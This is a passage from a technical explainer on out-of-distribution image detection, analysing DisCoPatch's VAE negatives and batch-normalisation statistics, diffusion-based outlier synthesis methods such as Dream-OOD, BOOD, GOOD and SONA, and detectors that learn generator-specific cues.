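$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}[\log D(x)] - \mathbb{E}[\log(1-D(\hat{x}))] - \mathbb{E}[\log(1-D(\tilde{x}))]$$

and the VAE minimises

$$L_{VAE} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + w_{KL}\,K - w_{rec}\,\mathbb{E}[\log D(\hat{x})] - w_{gen}\,\mathbb{E}[\log D(\tilde{x})]$$

The penalty K is the KL divergence between the encoder's bell curves and the standard one, summed over the code numbers:

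$$K = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log\sigma_j^2\right)$$

The last two terms of the VAE's loss are adversarial, since they fall when the discriminator classifies the VAE's output as real patches. The weights are w_KL = 0.0001 and w_rec = w_gen = 0.001. The discriminator's three terms have equal weight, so it trains on two negatives for every real patch. With a perfect VAE, the ideal D would therefore be 1/3 everywhere, not 1/2.

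These formulas differ from those in Caetano and colleagues' paper because its equations 4 and 5 use inconsistent sign conventions. Equation 4 is the discriminator's loss, in which a real patch contributes log(1 − D) and a negative contributes log D. They call this cross-entropy, but cross-entropy has a minus sign in front of each term, which would make D the probability that a patch is fake. In equation 5, the VAE lowers its loss by raising D on its own output, which fools the discriminator only if D is the probability that a patch is real.

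The released code is a better guide than the equations. Restoring the minus signs in equation 4 but leaving equation 5 unchanged would train the VAE to make patches that are easy to recognise as fake. Minimising equation 4 as printed would make the two directions agree, but that loss has no minimum because it keeps falling as D approaches 1 on a real patch, and the result no longer estimates a density ratio. The published pseudocode omits the adversarial terms and updates the VAE with the plain VAE loss.

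The code should also reveal whether the squared error is a sum or an average, which makes a large difference with weights this small. A colour patch has 12,288 values. Suppose that each value in a reconstruction is off by 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1, and that the discriminator gives the reconstruction D = 0.1. For the penalty K, suppose that every code number has μ = 1 and σ = 0.5. The terms then have these sizes:

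| Term | Size |
| --- | --- |
| Squared error, summed over the patch | 123 |
| Squared error, averaged over the patch | 0.01 |
| Penalty K, after weighting | 0.084 |
| Adversarial term for the reconstruction, after weighting | 0.0023 |

The printed formula uses a sum, which leaves the adversarial term and the penalty on the codes with little influence. The VAE would then get little training in fooling the discriminator. The encoder could also place its codes far from the standard normal distribution, so that random codes land where the decoder has not been trained, and the generated samples might look nothing like photographs. With an average, the adversarial term has some influence, and the penalty is strong enough to make the reconstructions blurrier. Changing the patch size or the type of average may therefore produce very different negatives from the same three weights.

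### What each kind of negative should teach

As the one-feature example illustrated, reconstructions are supposed to teach the discriminator to reject patches with too little fine detail, and generated samples are supposed to teach it to reject patches with too much. Caetano and colleagues add that training the VAE to produce more realistic images should narrow the range of detail that the discriminator accepts. As the negatives become more like the real patches, the discriminator has to tell them apart by smaller differences.

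The argument about reconstructions is the stronger of the two, since squared error is a well-understood cause of blur. For generated samples, Caetano and colleagues cite research showing that GAN images often differ severely from real ones at high frequencies. But that difference needn't be an excess of high-frequency content, and DisCoPatch's samples come from a VAE decoder. Random VAE samples are usually blurry too.

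The two might still differ in the way the argument requires, for one reason. If the decoder adds random texture with variance v to every pixel, the expected squared error of a reconstruction rises by v per pixel, so training discourages such texture. A generated sample has no original to compare with, so only the discriminator limits its texture. But the same decoder makes both, and it can't easily learn to add texture for only one kind of code unless the two kinds look different. The comparison of spectra described earlier would show whether it has learned to.

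Both kinds of negative might also contain a grid. The decoder enlarges its output with transposed convolutions whose filters are three values wide and move two pixels at a time. Along a row, the output pixels alternately receive one and two contributions. In two dimensions, this means one, two or four:

| | Even column | Odd column |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Even row | 1 | 2 |
| Odd row | 2 | 4 |

Unless the filters learn to compensate, the VAE's images will have a faint checkerboard pattern like the one in GAN images, and the discriminator could rely on that instead of on blur or noise. The adversarial terms should help because they reward the VAE for removing whatever cue the discriminator currently uses, but their weights are only 0.001, so the effect may be small.

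One advantage of the VAE's limits is that its images will probably never become too realistic to be useful, which may have happened with Kong and Ramanan's GANs. The VAE compresses 12,288 values into 1,024, and its main loss favours blur. Caetano and colleagues argue that the quality of the negatives is less critical when both networks train together, since the discriminator keeps adapting to them. They also suggest trying better reconstructors and diffusion models, but Mirzae and colleagues' results with very realistic negatives suggest that better generators won't necessarily make better detectors.

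### How batch normalisation works

The negatives are only half of DisCoPatch's design. The other half is an unusual use of batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales every channel of a network. For a value x in a given channel, the layer computes

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where γ and β are learned, and μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation. In a convolutional network, both cover every image or patch in the batch and every position within it.

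In standard training, μ and σ come from the current batch, so their values there are μ_B and σ_B. The layer also keeps a running average, which it updates with each batch:

$$\mu_R \leftarrow (1-m)\,\mu_R + m\,\mu_B$$

The same rule applies to σ, and m is usually 0.1. After training, the layer normally uses these stored averages, so the output for one image doesn't depend on the other images in the batch. DisCoPatch's discriminator keeps using the current batch's statistics instead, which is equivalent to setting m to 1.

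This choice rests on the two-domain hypothesis, which comes from work on adversarial examples, images altered slightly to mislead a classifier. According to the hypothesis, clean and adversarial images form separate domains with different means and variances in the batch-normalisation layers. Caetano and colleagues apply the idea to real patches and the VAE's output, and then to ID and OOD images. They argue that if a batch contains only one kind of image, its statistics help the discriminator tell which kind it is.

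It isn't obvious how the discriminator can do this, because subtracting a batch's own mean and dividing by its own standard deviation removes exactly those two numbers. Take a channel that responds to edges, and suppose that it has four values in each batch:

| Batch | Before normalisation | After normalisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real patches with one sharp edge | 0, 0, 0, 4 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
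| The same patches at half the contrast | 0, 0, 0, 2 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| Patches with fine texture everywhere | 0, 2, 0, 2 | −1, 1, −1, 1 |

The change of contrast disappears completely, but the texture remains visible because its values are distributed differently around the mean. The leaky ReLU then removes most of each negative value. This leaves an average of about 0.43 for the sharp edge and 0.50 for the texture, a difference the next layer can use. Normalising by the batch therefore discards the overall level and strength of each feature and keeps the shape of its distribution. This could well help a detector, since photographs vary a lot in brightness and contrast even when nothing is wrong with them, but it uses the statistics less directly than the two-domain hypothesis suggests. DisCoPatch lists a layer-by-layer analysis of what the discriminator keeps and suppresses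 as future work.

It is unclear how DisCoPatch detects images with altered contrast, on which its average AUROC is 96.7%. Evenly lowering a photograph's contrast changes the first convolution's output only by a constant factor and a constant shift, except at the borders of each patch. Normalising over patches from that photograph cancels both. One possible cue is rounding. An image file stores brightness as whole numbers, so if the contrast falls to a tenth, normalisation enlarges the rounding errors tenfold along with the picture. Other possible cues are the patch borders and traces of saving or resizing the altered files.

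*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (Song, Song and Ermon, 2019) had already used the rest of the batch as evidence. Batch normalisation makes the likelihood a generative model assigns to one image depend on the other images in its batch, and the paper used this dependence to improve detection. DisCoPatch does something similar with a discriminator.

### What a batch of whole images reveals

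To see how much the discriminator relies on the current batch, Caetano and colleagues trained a version on whole 256 × 256 images instead of patches, then tested it with different statistics, keeping the learned weights fixed. The table shows its AUROC on near-OOD images.

| Statistics used at test time | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Stored averages from training | 38.4% |
| Current batch, one image | 64.9% |
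| Current batch, 256 images that are all ID or all OOD | 100% |

The same discriminator goes from worse than chance to perfect, so its output clearly depends on how the layers normalise, though it is less clear why.

The low AUROC with stored averages, 38.4%, may come from a mismatch between training and testing. During training, real patches or images go through the discriminator separately from the VAE's output, and each set is normalised with its own statistics. The running average mixes these statistics, so at test time the discriminator normalises images in a way it never did in training. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROC to 61.6%, close to the 64.9% for batches of one. The scores may therefore be about equally informative in both cases, but rank the images in the wrong direction when stored averages are used.

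The perfect score is partly a result of the test's design. All 256 images in a batch come from the same side, and the normalisation lets each image influence the others' scores. The discriminator therefore only has to detect whether the batch as a whole is unusual, which is far easier than detecting whether a single image is.

For a rough estimate of how much easier this is, suppose that the scores of ID and OOD images follow bell curves with the same spread. An AUROC of 64.9% then means the centres of the two curves are 0.54 standard deviations apart. Averaging 256 independent scores makes each curve 16 times narrower, which puts the centres 8.7 standard deviations apart and makes the AUROC practically 100%. Batch normalisation doesn't average scores this simply, and images from one data set aren't fully independent. But even weak evidence from single images would be enough to explain a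 perfect result for such large batches.

Few detectors receive images in batches like that. Someone who knew that 256 incoming images were either all normal or all abnormal would often also know where they came from. One exception is a detector that checks images from a single machine, where a fault may affect every image the machine takes. Unrelated photographs arriving in a stream would have to be grouped into such batches some other way.

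### Making a batch from one image

DisCoPatch solves this by making a batch from a single image. At test time, it takes N random patches from the image, normalises them together and averages the discriminator's outputs for them. Caetano and colleagues add N to the model's name, so DisCoPatch-64 uses 64 patches.

Normalizing patches from several images together would make each image's score depend on the others. If half the patches came from a noisy image and half from a clean one, the layer would use a mean and standard deviation that fit neither. Processing images one at a time avoids this but wastes the GPU's capacity. Caetano and colleagues therefore wrote a layer called PatchNorm2D, which keeps the learned γ and β but computes μ and σ separately for each image's patches. With ten images of 64 patches each, the discriminator processes all 640 patches at once, normalizing them in ten groups.

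Patches also give the layers more values for estimating each channel's mean. In the whole-image version, the last convolutional layer has a 4 × 4 grid, so a batch of one image gives only 16 values per channel, while 64 patches give 1,024. If the values were independent, the error in the estimated mean would fall from 25% of a standard deviation to about 3%. The real improvement is smaller because neighbouring values are usually similar and the patches overlap.

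Caetano and colleagues tested between 4 and 512 patches per image, and performance levelled off near 64. One possible explanation is that 64 random patches already cover most of the image. Sixteen patches could tile the image if they didn't overlap, but random patches leave gaps. The chance of missing a given pixel near the centre is about 63% with 4 patches, 16% with 16, and under 0.1% with 64, so any more patches mostly repeat the same pixels. Patches cover pixels near the edges less often, and almost always miss the very corners.

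The method suits faults that affect the whole image, such as noise from a bad sensor, because all 64 patches provide evidence of them. A small foreign object is harder to detect. If it appears in 4 of the 64 patches, and those score 0.1 while the others score 0.9, the average is still 0.85. Using the lowest patch scores instead of the average would make small objects easier to find, but it would probably also raise more false alarms.

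Training and testing don't match perfectly here either, because a training batch mixes patches from many photographs, while a test group comes from one. This could be a problem for a photograph of a clear sky. Normalising its patches by their own small standard deviation amplifies the faint noise in the sky, and the discriminator rarely if ever saw real patches treated like that during training. DisCoPatch's benchmark results show that the method works overall despite this mismatch, but before using such a detector it is worth checking whether the held-out ID images with the lowest scores are mostly plain ones.

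Caetano and colleagues also expect the patches to improve what the discriminator learns. Batch normalisation can make networks rely on fragile features, which small changes to an image easily disturb. Training on patches should favour features that are reliable across different parts of an image.

### How much is due to the negatives

The most informative test replaces batch normalisation with group normalisation (GroupNorm). GroupNorm divides a layer's channels into groups and normalises each group within a single patch, so one patch's result doesn't depend on the others. The table gives the AUROC for the patch version of DisCoPatch with each type of normalisation. The share of wrongly ranked pairs is 100% minus the AUROC.

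| OOD images | GroupNorm | BatchNorm | Wrongly ranked pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near-OOD | 85.0% | 95.1% | 15.0% to 4.9% |
| Far-OOD | 81.0% | 96.6% | 19.0% to 3.4% |
| Covariate shift | 78.5% | 97.2% | 21.5% to 2.8% |

With GroupNorm, the discriminator still does far better than guessing, even though its only training examples of abnormal images came from the VAE. The negatives are therefore enough to train a moderately good detector, but not a leading one. On near-OOD images, the GroupNorm version would fall behind the largest version of NNGuide, which averages 89.2%.

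Batch normalisation reduces the number of wrongly ranked pairs by a factor of about 3 for near-OOD images, 6 for far-OOD images and 8 for covariate shift. This order makes sense if batch normalisation mainly helps by combining evidence from many patches, because blur and noise affect nearly every patch of an image, while unfamiliar content may be visible in only some. The factors also mean that the detector depends most on batch normalisation for covariate shift, which is the kind of shift the negatives are supposed to imitate.

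The GroupNorm version keeps 78% of the full detector's advantage over guessing (its margin above 50%) on near-OOD images, 67% on far-OOD images and 60% on covariate shift. These percentages don't isolate the effect of the negatives, because the GroupNorm version also benefits from the patches and presumably from averaging their scores. The effects of the negatives and batch statistics also depend on each other, since batch statistics can only help a discriminator that has learned from the negatives which patterns are suspicious. Changing the normalisation may even change the negatives, because the VAE trains against the discriminator.

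Using patches seems to help in itself. On near-OOD images, the whole-image version reached 64.9% when it normalised each image alone, against 85.0% for patches with GroupNorm. Neither uses information from other images, and the patch version doesn't share statistics between patches either. The comparison is imperfect because the whole-image version was trained with large mixed batches but tested on one image at a time.

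None of these tests changes the negatives, so they can't show whether a detector needs both reconstructions and generated samples. Four more training runs would test this, using reconstructions alone and generated samples alone, each with BatchNorm and with GroupNorm. At about 30 hours per run, they would take five days on one H100. A fifth run could use real patches with added blur or noise as the negatives. If it did as well as the others, nobody would need to train the VAE, although the detector might then recognise only the kinds of blur and noise it was trained on.

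## Making negatives with text-to-image diffusion models

In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Mirzaei and colleagues stopped training a diffusion model early to get flawed images. Since 2023, several groups have instead used fully trained text-to-image models to make clean images of things outside the ID classes. These negatives should teach a detector the boundaries of the ID classes rather than the fine detail of normal images.

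The density ratio shows the difference. When negatives share the real images' content c, p(c) cancels and only the amount of detail h matters, as in the earlier example. If the negatives have normal detail but different content, p(h) cancels instead:

$$D = \frac{p_{in}(c)}{p_{in}(c)+p_{neg}(c)}$$

A blurred photograph of a dog then gets the same score as a sharp one. This is fine if blurry dogs count as ID, as they do in OpenOOD, but the detector would be poor at catching degraded images from a faulty X-ray machine. In practice the cancellation is only approximate. A diffusion model's decoder produces every negative but no ID image, so a network could also tell them apart by the traces the decoder leaves.

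### Dream-OOD: prompts that no words express

The obvious way to get such images is to prompt the model with the names of things outside the ID classes. But someone has to write the list, and the most useful negatives lie close to the ID classes, where there may be no name for what the picture should show. Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*, avoid words altogether. Stable Diffusion, the generator they use, converts a class name y into a list of numbers T(y), called a token embedding, and draws a picture to match. Their method, Dream-OOD, changes those numbers directly:

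1. Train an image encoder so that its output for a photograph, scaled to length 1 and written z, points in the same direction as the embedding of the photograph's class name.
2. Find photographs at the edge of the data. These are the ones whose z is far from its k-th nearest neighbour among the training images.
3. Add Gaussian noise to such a z several times and keep the result that lies farthest from the training data.
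4. Scale this vector to the length of an ordinary token embedding, put it in the prompt where the class name would be, and generate an image.
5. Train a classifier on the ID classes, with an extra loss that separates the real images from the generated ones.

The loss in step 1 is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(T(y)\cdot z/t)}{\sum_j \exp(T(y_j)\cdot z/t)}$$

with t = 0.1. Suppose there are two classes, and an image has a similarity T(y)·z of 0.8 with its own class name and 0.5 with the other. The probability of the correct class is then e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁵), or 95%.

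The extra loss in step 5 works on a single number, the energy. If f_k(x) is the classifier's raw score for class k, then

$$E(x) = -\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

Raw class scores of 8, 1 and 0 give an energy of −8.0, while 1, 1 and 0 give −1.9, so a low energy means at least one class fits well. A small network turns the energy into a probability D(x) that the image is real, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss used for a GAN's discriminator. D(x) is also the detector's score at test time. Since D(x) depends only on the energy, training has to change the classifier so that real and generated images get different energies.

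The amount of noise in step 3 matters most. Du and colleagues got the best results on ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes, with a variance of 0.03. At 0.2 the images were too far from the ID classes to help. (Anyone reimplementing this should check the released code. Stable Diffusion 1.4's token embeddings have 768 numbers, so noise with a variance of 0.03 is about 4.8 times as long as z. If 0.03 is really the standard deviation, the noise is only 0.83 times as long.)

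With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, Dream-OOD had an average FPR95 of 40.3% over five OOD sets, compared with 80.2% for an ordinary classifier's energy score. On ImageNet-100 the improvement was smaller, from 48.7% to 38.8%, and ReAct, a post-hoc method that caps unusually strong features, reached 41.2% without any generated images. Dream-OOD barely affected classification accuracy. Lee and colleagues' GAN had an FPR95 above 85% on both ID sets in the same tests, and it cut accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 79.0% to 70.1%. Lee and colleagues had found no such drop on CIFAR-10.

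The CIFAR-100 average combines very different results. FPR95 was 1.1% on iSUN, 24.3% on LSUN and 70.9% on Places365, although all three consist mainly of photographs of scenes, so content can't easily explain the gap. Resizing is one possible cause. Stable Diffusion's large images have to be shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels for this test, and the detector may have learned to reject images shrunk in a similar way.

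Du and colleagues also compared other ways of choosing the embedding. The table gives AUROC on ImageNet-100.

| Negatives | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| None (energy of an ordinary classifier) | 89.5% |
| Names of the other 900 ImageNet classes | 87.8% |
| Class-name embeddings with Gaussian noise | 89.9% |
| Averages of two class-name embeddings | 90.8% |
| Class-name embeddings with learned noise | 91.5% |
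| Dream-OOD | 92.0% |

Prompting with the real names of other classes gave worse results than using no negatives. Averaging two class names helped little, and Du and colleagues observed that the resulting pictures usually still showed an in-distribution class. Dream-OOD beat learned noise by about as much as Dream-OOD's results varied between runs (0.4 points), so the exact sampling method may matter less than staying near the data.

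### BOOD: crossing the boundary between classes

A sparse region of the embedding space isn't necessarily near a boundary between classes. Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, therefore look for the boundary explicitly. They keep Dream-OOD's overall design, including the generator and the 100,000 images, but replace steps 2 and 3. Starting from the embedding z of a training image of class y, they repeat

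$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_z\,\ell(z,y)\big)$$

where ℓ is the classification loss. Each step moves every number in z by α = 0.015 in the direction that makes class y less likely. The number of steps until the predicted class changes measures the distance to the boundary. BOOD selects the 5% of embeddings with the fewest steps, pushes them across the boundary and two steps further, and decodes them into images.

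On CIFAR-100, average FPR95 fell from Dream-OOD's 40.31% to 10.67%. On ImageNet-100 it fell less, from 38.76% to 35.37%, and AUROC rose from 92.0% to 92.4%. Liao and colleagues took Dream-OOD's figures from the original paper, so differences in training may have contributed to both gaps.

Their own ablation on CIFAR-100 avoids that problem:

| Images decoded from | FPR95 | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
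| Embeddings near the boundary, not moved | 99.6% | 7.8% |
| Random embeddings, pushed to the boundary | 44.3% | 89.8% |
| Embeddings near the boundary, pushed across it | 10.7% | 97.4% |

Nearly all of BOOD's advantage on CIFAR-100 comes from the choice of starting points, which is surprising because both kinds end up near a boundary. Liao and colleagues appear to have used results on the OOD test sets to choose settings such as the two extra steps, which would make the 10.7% figure somewhat optimistic. Because the gain on ImageNet-100 is so small, it would be unwise to expect a fourfold reduction on new data.

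The negatives in the first row were made without the push, so they show ordinary members of the ID classes, and training on them lowers the score of content that the detector should accept. As a result, OOD images nearly always score as more normal than ID images. This suggests that the detector responds to what the negatives show. If it had relied only on the decoder's traces, real ID and real OOD images should have scored about the same, for an AUROC near 50%.

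One difficulty with the idea remains, which is that an embedding that has crossed the boundary from wolves to huskies may decode into an ordinary husky. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that too many steps can lead into another class. The boundaries they use also lie between known classes, whereas unknown images can differ from all of those classes. Still, BOOD's FPR95 of 5.4% on house numbers suggests that in practice its negatives also help detect images unlike any known class.

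### GOOD: steering the image with a classifier

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GOOD*, object to changing embeddings at all. A small change may leave the picture as it was or turn it into something unrelated, and it mostly affects the subject rather than the style. They instead prompt Stable Diffusion with the name of an ID class and steer the image away from that class while it forms. Each denoising step works as follows:

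1. The diffusion model predicts the noise ε̂ in the current image x_t. Subtracting it gives an estimate of the finished image:

$$x_{0|t} = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Here ᾱ_t is the product of the factors 1 − β from all the noising steps up to t.

2. An ordinary classifier, trained on the ID data, computes an OOD score for this estimate. "Image-level" guidance uses the energy, and "feature-level" guidance uses the distance to the k-th nearest training image in the classifier's feature space.
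3. The gradient of that score gives the change that would make the image look more OOD to the classifier. The sampler adds a multiple of this gradient and continues.

(The appendix of *GOOD* equates e^E with the sum of e^f_k, but by the definition of energy it is one divided by that sum. Following the appendix literally would steer images towards the ID data.)

Images generated with weak guidance are hard to tell from real ones, while strong guidance makes them too easy to reject. Gao and colleagues therefore mix many guidance strengths, and generate 12,500 images with image-level guidance and 10,500 with feature-level guidance. The stronger settings change style as well as subject, so these negatives may also teach the detector to reject unusual styles.

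GOOD's headline result on ImageNet-100 is an FPR95 of 17.7%, less than half of Dream-OOD's. The ablation shows where the improvement comes from:

| Negatives | Score at test time | FPR95 | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Energy | 48.7% | 89.5% |
| Image-level only | Energy | 32.2% | 92.3% |
| Feature-level only | Energy | 32.9% | 92.0% |
| Both | Energy | 30.8% | 92.8% |
| Both | Combined | 17.7% | 96.3% |

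The negatives account for about 18 of the 31 points, and a different test-time score for the other 13. That score is a weighted average of the energy and the nearest-neighbour distance. The weight depends on how much the distances in the whole test set differ from those of held-out ID images:

$$w = 1-\exp\big(-a\,\mathrm{KL}(q_{test}\,\|\,q_{ID})\big)$$

The detector gets information from the other test images, as DisCoPatch does with its batches of 256 images. Someone who receives one image at a time would have to fix w in advance and would probably get worse results. The fairer comparison is therefore 30.8% against 38.8% for Dream-OOD and 35.4% for BOOD, which is still an improvement.

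On CIFAR-100, GOOD reached an FPR95 of 25.7% with a generator for 512 × 512 images and 19.5% with a smaller one for 128 × 128 images. Gao and colleagues think the smaller model suits low-resolution data better and loses less information in resizing. Their CIFAR-100 table leaves out BOOD's 10.7%. Their classifier had an FPR95 of 48.3% before any training on negatives, far lower than the 80.2% that Du and colleagues started from, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable anyway.

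### SONA: changing the object and keeping the background

Dream-OOD starts each picture from random noise, so a negative usually differs from the ID photographs in background as well as object. A classifier can then learn to reject unfamiliar backgrounds. *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon et al., 2025) argues that such a classifier will fail when an unknown animal stands in familiar grassland. The density ratio supports this argument, because if the negatives have the same backgrounds as the ID images, the background cancels and only the object can affect D.

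Their method, SONA, therefore edits real ID photographs. It adds a random amount of noise to a photograph, then removes the noise while replacing the object, for example a barn with an airliner. To find the object, it compares the noise that the model predicts with and without a prompt c:

$$\psi(z_t,c) = \varepsilon(z_t,c)-\varepsilon(z_t)$$

Here z_t is the noisy image in compressed form. The difference is large where the picture depends strongly on the prompt and small where it doesn't. Let M_S mark the places with the largest differences and M_N those with the smallest. With the prompts "barn" (ID) and "airliner" (OOD), the guidance is

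$$\Delta = -M_S^{ID}\,\psi^{ID} + M_N^{ID}\,\psi^{ID} + M_S^{OOD}\,(1-M_N^{ID})\,\psi^{OOD}$$

The first term removes the barn, the second preserves the background, and the third draws the airliner without painting over that background. The classifier then learns to assign equal probability to every class when given a negative. The printed loss for this is a sum of probabilities, which is constant, so a logarithm must be missing. Another term makes the features of each photograph and its edited copy less dependent on each other.

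Yoon and colleagues used 200 ImageNet classes as the ID data, and SSB-hard and NINCO as the near-OOD sets. The table gives average AUROC.

| Training | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No negatives, energy score | 82.5% | 90.9% |
| Outlier exposure with real images | 84.8% | 89.0% |
| Dream-OOD | 80.6% | 92.3% |
| SONA | 88.4% | 95.9% |

In the ablations, detection depended heavily on the quality of the negatives. When Yoon and colleagues applied the guidance to the whole picture instead of separate regions, near-OOD AUROC was 82.9%, hardly better than with no negatives. Removing the old object and adding a new one in the right region gave 84.6%. Actively preserving the background raised this to 88.4%, the largest single gain. The choice of new object mattered much less. Prompts from LAION, a collection of captioned web images, gave 87.3%, compared with 88.4% for random names from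 the other 800 ImageNet classes.

"Quality" here doesn't mean realism. Dream-OOD's images are realistic too, but they differ from the ID data in too many ways at once.

### What happened when others ran Dream-OOD

*BOOD* and *GOOD* reuse Dream-OOD's published figures in their comparisons. Yoon and colleagues report results on a new ID set, where Dream-OOD improved far-OOD detection but made near-OOD detection slightly worse than using no negatives. The original OOD sets were unlikely to reveal this weakness because most of them, such as textures, house numbers and scenes, are easy to distinguish from the ID classes by content.

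In *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) tuned Dream-OOD for each of four near-OOD tasks before running it. They also ran NCIS, a successor that places the negatives using a more flexible model of each class's embeddings. The table gives AUROC.

| ID data | OOD data | No negatives | Dream-OOD | NCIS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits in fixed colours | Digits in swapped colours | 85.6% | 96.0% | 96.7% |
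| Ten dog breeds | Five other breeds | 88.4% | 79.0% | 99.4% |
| Intact factory products | Defective ones | 94.9% | 94.7% | 96.5% |
| Retinas graded for diabetic damage | Other eye diseases | 69.7% | 73.4% | 75.3% |
| Average | | 84.6% | 85.8% | 92.0% |

Dream-OOD helped clearly on one task and slightly on another, but it didn't help on the factory products and did considerable harm on dogs. On the retinas, its FPR95 rose from 81.5% to 89.0%. NCIS improved AUROC on all four tasks, so not every diffusion method has this weakness. Karzanov and Detyniecki's own method, which makes its negatives as features rather than images, averaged 93.5%.

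These figures need caution, partly because the dog test has only 100 ID images. The baselines on dogs are also hard to reconcile. An ordinary classifier's highest raw score has an AUROC of 58.4%, but its energy has 88.4%. With ten classes, the negative of the energy exceeds the highest raw score by at most log 10, or 2.3, so the two should usually rank images similarly. The two results probably come from different classifiers or settings. Both re-runs also come from teams with a competing method. Still, both show that Dream-OOD's gains on its original benchmarks don't reliably carry over to near-OOD images.

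### Images and computing time

On ImageNet-100, Du and colleagues report 8.2 hours for the encoder, 10.1 hours for the images and 8.5 hours for the final training. The total is 26.8 hours, a little over three times the 8.2 hours for an ordinary classifier. They presumably ran several RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards in parallel, since they generated 100,000 images in 10.1 hours, or one every 0.36 seconds. Liao and colleagues report a lower total of about 16.7 hours for both Dream-OOD and BOOD, mainly because their encoder took only 0.6 hours.

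GOOD needs only 23,000 images, but each takes about 5.7 times as long to generate as an image made without guidance, so the sampling takes as long as generating about 131,000 unguided images. Gao and colleagues describe the total compute as comparable to or lower than that of earlier methods, which seems fair, since GOOD can use an existing classifier and skips the text-aligned encoder. SONA makes one negative for every training photograph, or roughly 250,000 for 200 ImageNet classes.

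All of this happens before deployment. Once deployed, the detector needs little more than one pass through an ordinary classifier, plus a nearest-neighbour search if it uses GOOD's combined score.

### Whether these methods really need no outlier data

Du and colleagues write that Dream-OOD needs only the ID data and the class names. But they note that Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-5B, a set of 5 billion captioned images from the public web. A collection that large must contain plants, street scenes, textures and house numbers, which the OOD test sets also contain. It may include some of the test photographs, though Du and colleagues don't measure the overlap. The text encoder was also trained on captioned images of far more than the ID classes.

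These methods avoid the work of collecting outlier images and removing any that show an ID class, which outlier exposure requires. The diffusion model needs no retraining, and the ID data determine which images it makes. Liao and colleagues add that some useful negatives show things that nobody could photograph. Having many real outliers also does not guarantee a better detector. On CIFAR-100, Du and colleagues got an FPR95 of 54.3% when they trained on 300,000 real images and 40.3% when they trained on their 100,000 generated ones, although AUROC was slightly higher with the real images (91.3% against 90.2%).

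So the claim holds only in the sense that the user doesn't have to collect outliers. Unlike a detector trained with DisCoPatch's VAE, the detector hasn't learned from ID data alone, so a benchmark that labels both "no outlier data" gives the diffusion methods an advantage. Having test classes in the pre-training data isn't the same as training on the test set, since the generator still has to produce something useful from them. To measure how much these classes help, one could train the generator on a web collection that excludes them and repeat the experiment.

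A more practical concern is whether the generator can produce the right kind of outlier. Web data cover everyday objects well, but real photographs of them are also easy to collect. For X-rays or retinal images, where outliers are scarce, the generator was probably trained on few relevant images. Liao and colleagues warn that BOOD may perform worse when the ID data differ greatly from the diffusion model's training data, and Dream-OOD's mixed results on retinal images are consistent with that. Generating images rather than features lets a radiologist look through a few hundred of them before training and reject the generator if they don't resemble anything a hospital might receive.

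## Checking what the detector has learned

A radiologist looking through generated images can judge their content, but can't see which cue a detector will use to recognise them. The detector is supposed to learn to recognise images from outside the intended distribution, but it may instead learn to recognise images made by a particular generator or saved by particular software. All of these rules give the right answers on the training images, so a low training loss doesn't show which one the detector has learned.

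A detector that has learned to recognise how image files were processed may look better on a benchmark than it is if the benchmark's ID and OOD images were processed differently.

### Detectors that recognise only their own generator

Most of the evidence about generator-specific cues comes from research on detecting AI-generated images. Classifiers in that field also train on real and generated images, but their purpose is to detect the generated ones. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) examined a classifier that an earlier group had trained on 360,000 real photographs and 360,000 images from ProGAN, an early GAN. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on images from other generators and the accompanying real images.

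| Generator | Real images | Generated images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CycleGAN | 98.6% | 62.9% |
| GauGAN | 99.4% | 59.1% |
| Latent diffusion | 99.6% | 3.1% |
| Guided diffusion | 99.1% | 4.7% |
| DALL-E | 99.6% | 4.9% |

Overall accuracy in the last three rows is about 52%, close to chance, because the classifier labelled nearly everything real. Ojha and colleagues describe the real class as a "sink" for any image without the GAN's traces. They also compared the average spectra of the fine detail in images from several generators. The spectra for CycleGAN and StarGAN had a clear repeating pattern, but those for two diffusion models didn't. They hypothesize that finding such a pattern was enough to separate the training images, so the network learned very little about what real photographs have in common.

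An OOD detector that learned only to recognize the generator's traces would accept nearly every OOD image, since photographs don't contain those traces. DisCoPatch's discriminator must have learned more than its own VAE's traces, because it rejects most of the OOD photographs in its benchmarks, none of which came from that VAE.

The ProGAN results may also overstate the danger for OOD detection. They are based on decisions at a fixed threshold, whereas an OOD detector's threshold comes from held-out ID images, so a detector could do badly by this measure and still rank images fairly well. The classifier was also trained with random blur and JPEG compression, which helped it recognise images from other GANs. A detector meant to flag blur can't be trained this way, because it would learn to ignore blur.

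### Pairs that differ only in the generator's traces

Researchers have since tried to remove every other difference between the real and generated training images. Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024) show in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* how easily one can be introduced by accident. They studied a detector whose generated training images all measured 256 × 256 pixels, while many of the real photographs were larger. A standard training step cut a random part out of each image and resized it to 256 × 256. This always enlarged the parts cut from generated images, but it could shrink those cut from larger photographs. For example, a part covering half of a 640 × 480 photograph has the same area as a square 392 pixels wide, so it has to be shrunk. The detector could therefore treat signs of shrinking as evidence that an image was real, and its prediction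 for the same image did change with the resolution at which the image was saved.

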